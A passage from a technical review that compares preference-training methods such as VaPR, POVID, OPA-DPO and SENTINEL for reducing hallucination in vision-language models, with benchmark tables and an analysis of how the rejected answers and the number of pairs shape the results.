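| MMHal-Bench score | 2.42 → 2.69 | – | 2.01 → 2.08 |

Some of the difference may come from the length of the descriptions. In the POVID paper, 66.8% of the untrained model's descriptions contain an invented object, and 12.7% of all mentioned objects are invented. In the OPA-DPO paper, these figures are 55.7% and 16.0%. If errors were independent, these figures would correspond to about eight mentioned objects per description in the POVID paper and about five in the OPA-DPO paper. Many of POVID's training pairs are long descriptions, so its benefit may be larger when the model is also tested on long ones.

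The two later papers may disagree because they tested different copies of the POVID model or used different decoding settings. Length is an unlikely reason, since both papers used Object HalBench and started from similar scores.

On POPE, Zhou and colleagues report a rise from 85.90 to 86.90. Wadhawan and colleagues started from the same 85.9 but measured only 86.0 for the released model. That is close to the 86.04 in POVID's own ablation for GPT-4V's edits without the noisy images, so the released model might lack the second training stage, though one matching number is weak evidence. Even so, a missing stage wouldn't explain the small change on Object HalBench, because the edits alone lowered the hallucination rate to 39.6% in Zhou and colleagues' test.

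On MMHal-Bench, the untrained model's scores in the two papers differ by 0.41, more than the 0.27 that POVID gained in its own paper. Comparing POVID's published score of 2.69 with the other paper's untrained score of 2.01 would make the gain look two and a half times as large. A fair comparison needs trained and untrained scores from the same test run.

### What the rejected answers contribute

Wadhawan and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train six models on VaPR's chosen answers alone. The table, calculated from their results, gives the average change in points over ten benchmarks and shows how DPO's results depend on the number of pairs.

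| Model | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | DPO, 3,000 pairs | DPO, 10,000 pairs | DPO, 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −1.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | −1.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | −6.4 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −5.3 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −7.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −8.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered all 60 scores, ten for each of six models. DPO on the full set of pairs raised 52 of them, lowered seven and left one unchanged. The chosen answers alone therefore can't account for the gains.

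LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on much of this text, and for Qwen2.5-VL the chosen answers are probably worse than what the model would write itself. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score on LLaVA-Bench fell from 101.4 to 80.2 after fine-tuning, within 0.3 points of what LLaVA-1.5 13B scored with VaPR's pairs. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to a dataset much smaller than their original training data.

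DPO avoids most of this damage, even though it uses the same chosen answers. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy the style of the older answers. In DPO, the wording shared by both answers in a VaPR pair largely cancels out of the loss, so the rejected answer both marks an error and keeps the model from copying the rest of the chosen answer too closely.

This explanation applies to rejected answers that resemble the chosen ones. Other rejected answers may be much less useful. Wadhawan and colleagues took the images and questions from a set of 10,000 VaPR pairs and made SIMA-style pairs for them, with the model being trained writing and judging both answers. They trained two LLaVA-1.5 and two Qwen2-VL models on each set with identical settings. VaPR's pairs gave better results in 38 of the 40 comparisons and equal results in the other two. With the SIMA-style pairs, 26 of the 40 scores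 were lower than before this training. For example, LLaVA-1.5 13B's NaturalBench score fell from 14.9 to 13.1 with SIMA-style pairs and rose to 17.4 with VaPR's.

The chosen answers also differ in this comparison, so some of VaPR's advantage may come from having a trusted correct answer. Running DPO on VaPR's chosen answers with less carefully made rejected answers would separate the two effects.

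Chosen answers can also be useful by themselves if they contain something new. OPA-DPO's fine-tuning stage reduced hallucination before any DPO, and training Qwen-VL-Chat only to imitate GPT-4V's answers improved it.

### More pairs and stronger models

Wadhawan and colleagues report average gains of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. These are averages of relative changes, so a rise from 16.8 to 20.6 on ConTextual, a test of reasoning about text in images, counts as 23%. LLaVA-1.5 7B gained an average of 2.3 points, and half of its total point gain came from LLaVA-Bench.

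To see whether the gains could be due to the selection of test questions, Wadhawan and colleagues drew half of each benchmark's questions at random, 1,000 times, and compared the models on each draw. A gain counted as significant if the trained model scored higher in at least 95% of the draws. Of the 60 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model, 30 showed a significant gain, including those on CV-Bench and NaturalBench for all six models. This method doesn't account for randomness in training, which could make the scores from a second run somewhat different.

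LLaVA-1.5 7B reached about three quarters of its final gain with 10,000 pairs. The Qwen2.5-VL models reached less than a third of theirs, and with 3,000 pairs they hadn't improved. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that stronger models need more pairs because their earlier training has shaped them more firmly. However, a larger dataset also meant more training steps. With the published settings of five epochs and 32 pairs per step, 3,000 pairs give about 470 steps and 30,000 pairs about 4,700. Training longer on the small set would show how much the additional pairs contribute.

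OPA-DPO also benefits from more data, although its training sets are much smaller. When Yang and colleagues doubled the samples from 2,400 to 4,800, the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 11.6%. Even with 600 samples, OPA-DPO beat most of the other methods on measures of hallucination.

Training on more pairs can also lower a model's score. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge and reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 45.7 before training, then 45.3, 45.1 and 44.9 as the number of pairs increased. Qwen2-VL 7B declined in the same way, from 50.7 to 50.0. The drops are small but consistent, and VaPR's pairs cover little of the knowledge that MMMU requires.

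The Qwen2.5-VL models may also gain less because they rarely make the errors that GPT-4o wrote into the rejected answers. All six models trained on the same pairs. SENTINEL and HII-DPO instead build new pairs from each model's own mistakes, and both cut Qwen2.5-VL 7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by more than two thirds. Object HalBench is narrower than VaPR's ten benchmarks, but these results show that pairs can still change a newer model considerably. Using the model's own answers does not guarantee a large gain, however. ViPSy also uses them, and it helped newer models much less than LLaVA-1.5.

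### Pairs that teach distrust of images

Preference pairs can also change which source of information a model relies on. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) studied this with passages given to a model either as ordinary text or as a picture of the text.

Lee and colleagues built 1,834 pairs from NQ-SWAP, a dataset of factual questions with passages in which a false answer replaces the true one. The model receives each passage as an image. The chosen answer is the true one, and the rejected answer is the false one in the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on these pairs with DPO for one epoch.

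For the test, they used another dataset and gave the model two passages at once, one as text and one as an image. The passages support different answers, and both contradict what the model answered without them. If $I$ is the share of questions for which the model gives the image's answer in all three attempts, and $T$ is the same share for the text's answer, the preference for images is

$$G = 100 \cdot \frac{I - T}{I + T}$$

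A value of 100 means the model follows only the image, −100 means it follows only the text, and 0 means it follows each equally often. The last column converts $G$ into the image's share of all answers that consistently followed one of the two passages.

| Order of the passages | $G$ before and after DPO | Image's share |
|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | 68.47 → 65.57 | 84% → 83% |
| Image, then text | −68.89 → −88.08 | 16% → 6% |

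Before training, the model usually followed whichever passage came second. DPO barely weakened this preference when the image came second, and strengthened it when the text came second. Averaged over both orders, the share of answers that followed the image fell from 41.1% to 38.2%. The values of $G$ suggest that nearly all of this decline came from cases where the text came second.

Every pair rejects an answer taken from an image, never one taken from a text passage. The model can therefore lower the loss by giving less weight to every passage in an image, just as it can by generally preferring "yes" when most chosen answers are "yes". A more balanced dataset would also include misleading text and reliable images.

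Lee and colleagues had more success with supervised fine-tuning on 2,620 examples. About 70% were questions with a misleading image, and the rest paired an image with a claim that contradicted it. This training reduced $G$ from 73.82 to 52.04 with the image second and moved it from −68.97 to −67.07 with the image first. The model also followed reliable images slightly more often, in 83.9% of cases instead of 80.4%. But this run used additional data and twice the learning rate, so it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning works better than DPO for this purpose.

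Asking the model to consider both sources had a larger effect than either kind of training. With this instruction, $G$ was 45.69 when the image came second and −17.54 when it came first. The same instruction made GPT-5.4 less balanced in both orders, so it isn't a general solution.

### Contrasts and the changes that followed

The table lists two measured changes for each contrast. Every row compares the model before and after training, except the cropped-images row, which compares ordinary DPO with DPO plus the image contrast and anchor.

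| Chosen over rejected | Model | Main change | Another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer over a closely matched false one (VaPR) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | NaturalBench 12.7 → 14.5 | POPE 85.9 → 85.4 |
| Correct answer over inserted and noise-induced errors (POVID, later test) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Object HalBench 55.7% → 50.7% | AMBER Hal 34.7% → 34.3% |
| Own answer with fewer false claims over one with more (RLAIF-V) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | AMBER Hal 34.7% → 16.2% | POPE 85.9 → 78.9 |
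| Trusted or corrected answer over the model's own, after fine-tuning (OPA-DPO) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | AMBER Hal 34.7% → 11.6% | AMBER coverage 51.6% → 47.9% |
| Sentence without invented objects over one with them (SENTINEL) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Object HalBench 15.0% → 4.7% | MM-Vet almost unchanged |
| Right image over a cropped one (mDPO) | Bunny 3B | MMHal-Bench 2.28 → 2.96 | AMBER coverage 74.1% → 67.4% |
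| Answers guided by true hints over ones guided by false hints (HalluVL-DPO) | Qwen2-VL 7B | False premises rejected 19.2% → 63.4% | True premises rejected 12.0% → 24.7% |
| Solution with a right result over one with a wrong result (MPO) | InternVL2-8B | MathVista 58.3 → 67.0 | MathVision 20.4 → 25.7 |
| True answer over a false one from an image (Lee and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Image-following 41.1% → 38.2% | $G$ with the image first −68.9 → −88.1 |

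The second measure often gets worse when training makes one kind of mistake rarer and the opposite mistake more common. For example, a model that names fewer absent objects may miss more present ones, and a model that disputes more false premises may also dispute more true ones. Developers can therefore work out before training which opposite mistake the pairs might encourage, and test for it.
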